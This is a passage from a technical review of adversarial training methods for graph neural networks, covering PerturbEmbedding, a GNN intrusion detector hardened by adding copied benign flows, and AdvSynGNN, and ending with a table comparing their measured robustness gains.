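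The printed numbers support a gain in clean accuracy from PerturbEmbedding much more clearly than a gain in robustness to edge changes. To test robustness, Yang and colleagues added random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, and used PGD and a poisoning attack called Metattack to change 5% of edges in three graphs. They describe PerturbEmbedding as the most robust method, but show these results only in plots without printed values. They don't say whether the test nodes were absent during training or whether the attacks targeted the defended networks.

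Random noise worked about as well as learned noise in PerturbEmbedding. Across 21 combinations of networks and graphs, the random version was more accurate in 11 and the learned version in 10.

### Extra traffic in a computer network

In some applications, the attacker's options suggest which perturbations to use in training. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that look for malicious traffic. Each node is a network endpoint, and each edge is a traffic flow with features such as its duration and number of bytes. The GNN classifies edges, rather than nodes, as benign or malicious.

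An intruder who controls a computer can open extra connections but cannot delete other computers' traffic or edit the recorded features. The training method imitates the extra connections without any search. After 100 epochs on clean data, it copies benign flows, moves both ends of each copy to endpoints with very few connections, and adds the copies to the graph. The number of copies grows in stages over another 100 epochs. The copies keep their original traffic features, so they remain plausible.

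The researchers used two public datasets, CTU-13 for botnets and TON-IoT for attacks on connected devices, and trained a separate detector for each of 13 threats. They held out 20% of the flows and built a separate test graph from them. The detectors had not seen these flows, but the paper does not say whether some of the endpoints also appeared in the training data.

They tested three attacks, which add benign flows from compromised computers, malicious flows from the same computers, or new nodes. Adding benign flows usually did the most damage. For the Menti botnet, it lowered the ordinary detector's average detection rate to 2.7%, while the retrained detector averaged 92.6%. These averages must leave out the unattacked graph, because the ordinary detector found every malicious flow there. Adding new nodes had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

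Menti is the best case. Galli and colleagues also report clear gains for four other threats, but they show most of the other detection rates under attack only in plots, and no retrained detector was perfect. On clean traffic, the average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, barely changed, rising from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT.

The attackers could not observe the detector's predictions and sent their extra flows to random computers, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an intruder studied the detector and chose connections to defeat it. The most damaging attack also resembles the changes used in training, since both add benign flows. Still, the method protects against a realistic intruder with little downside, and it stays within limits that an unrestricted edge search would not apply.

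### Learned edge flips and the overall comparison

In *AdvSynGNN*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) replace the search with a generator network that learns to propose edge flips. A second network penalizes graphs that look unrealistic, and the classifier trains on the remaining graphs. In their main robustness test, they deleted 5% of a protein graph's edges at random and added another 5%. AdvSynGNN's score fell by 2.05% of its original value, compared with 7.95% for a GCN. Earlier attack experiments, in which random choices had little effect, suggest that random changes are a weak test. AdvSynGNN also differs from the GCN in its architecture and several other components, so the gap does not measure the effect of the learned flips alone.

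| Method | What training changes | Test nodes unseen? | Adaptive attacks? | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-GSE | Edge entries and pattern strengths | Yes | Not stated | From −0.5 to +9.2 points over edge-flip training on five graphs |
| FLAG | Features | Not stated | No attack | Clean accuracy up 2.3 points on products, score down 0.8 on proteins |
| SepAT | Features | No | Only its own feature attack | +25.3 points on Cora, +17.8 on Citeseer, +2.0 on Pubmed |
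| PerturbEmbedding | Hidden representations | Not stated | Not stated | Clean accuracy up as much as 5.8 points for a GCN; robustness only in plots |
| Random weight noise | Weights | Not stated | Not stated | Clean accuracy up 2.4 points for a GCN on Squirrel |
| Intrusion detection | Added benign flows | Flows yes, endpoints not stated | No | Detection of Menti up from 2.7% to 92.6% |
| AdvSynGNN | Learned edge flips | Not stated | No, random changes | Relative loss of 2.05%, against 7.95% for a GCN |

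Random perturbations deserve more careful testing. RndGSE and the intrusion detectors gained robustness without a gradient search, and random noise matched learned noise in PerturbEmbedding's clean results. It would be useful to train GPRGNN on random edge changes, with the same budget and pseudo-labels as LR-BCD training, and attack both versions on the same unseen nodes. If their accuracies were similar, defenders could avoid most of the computation that adversarial training requires.
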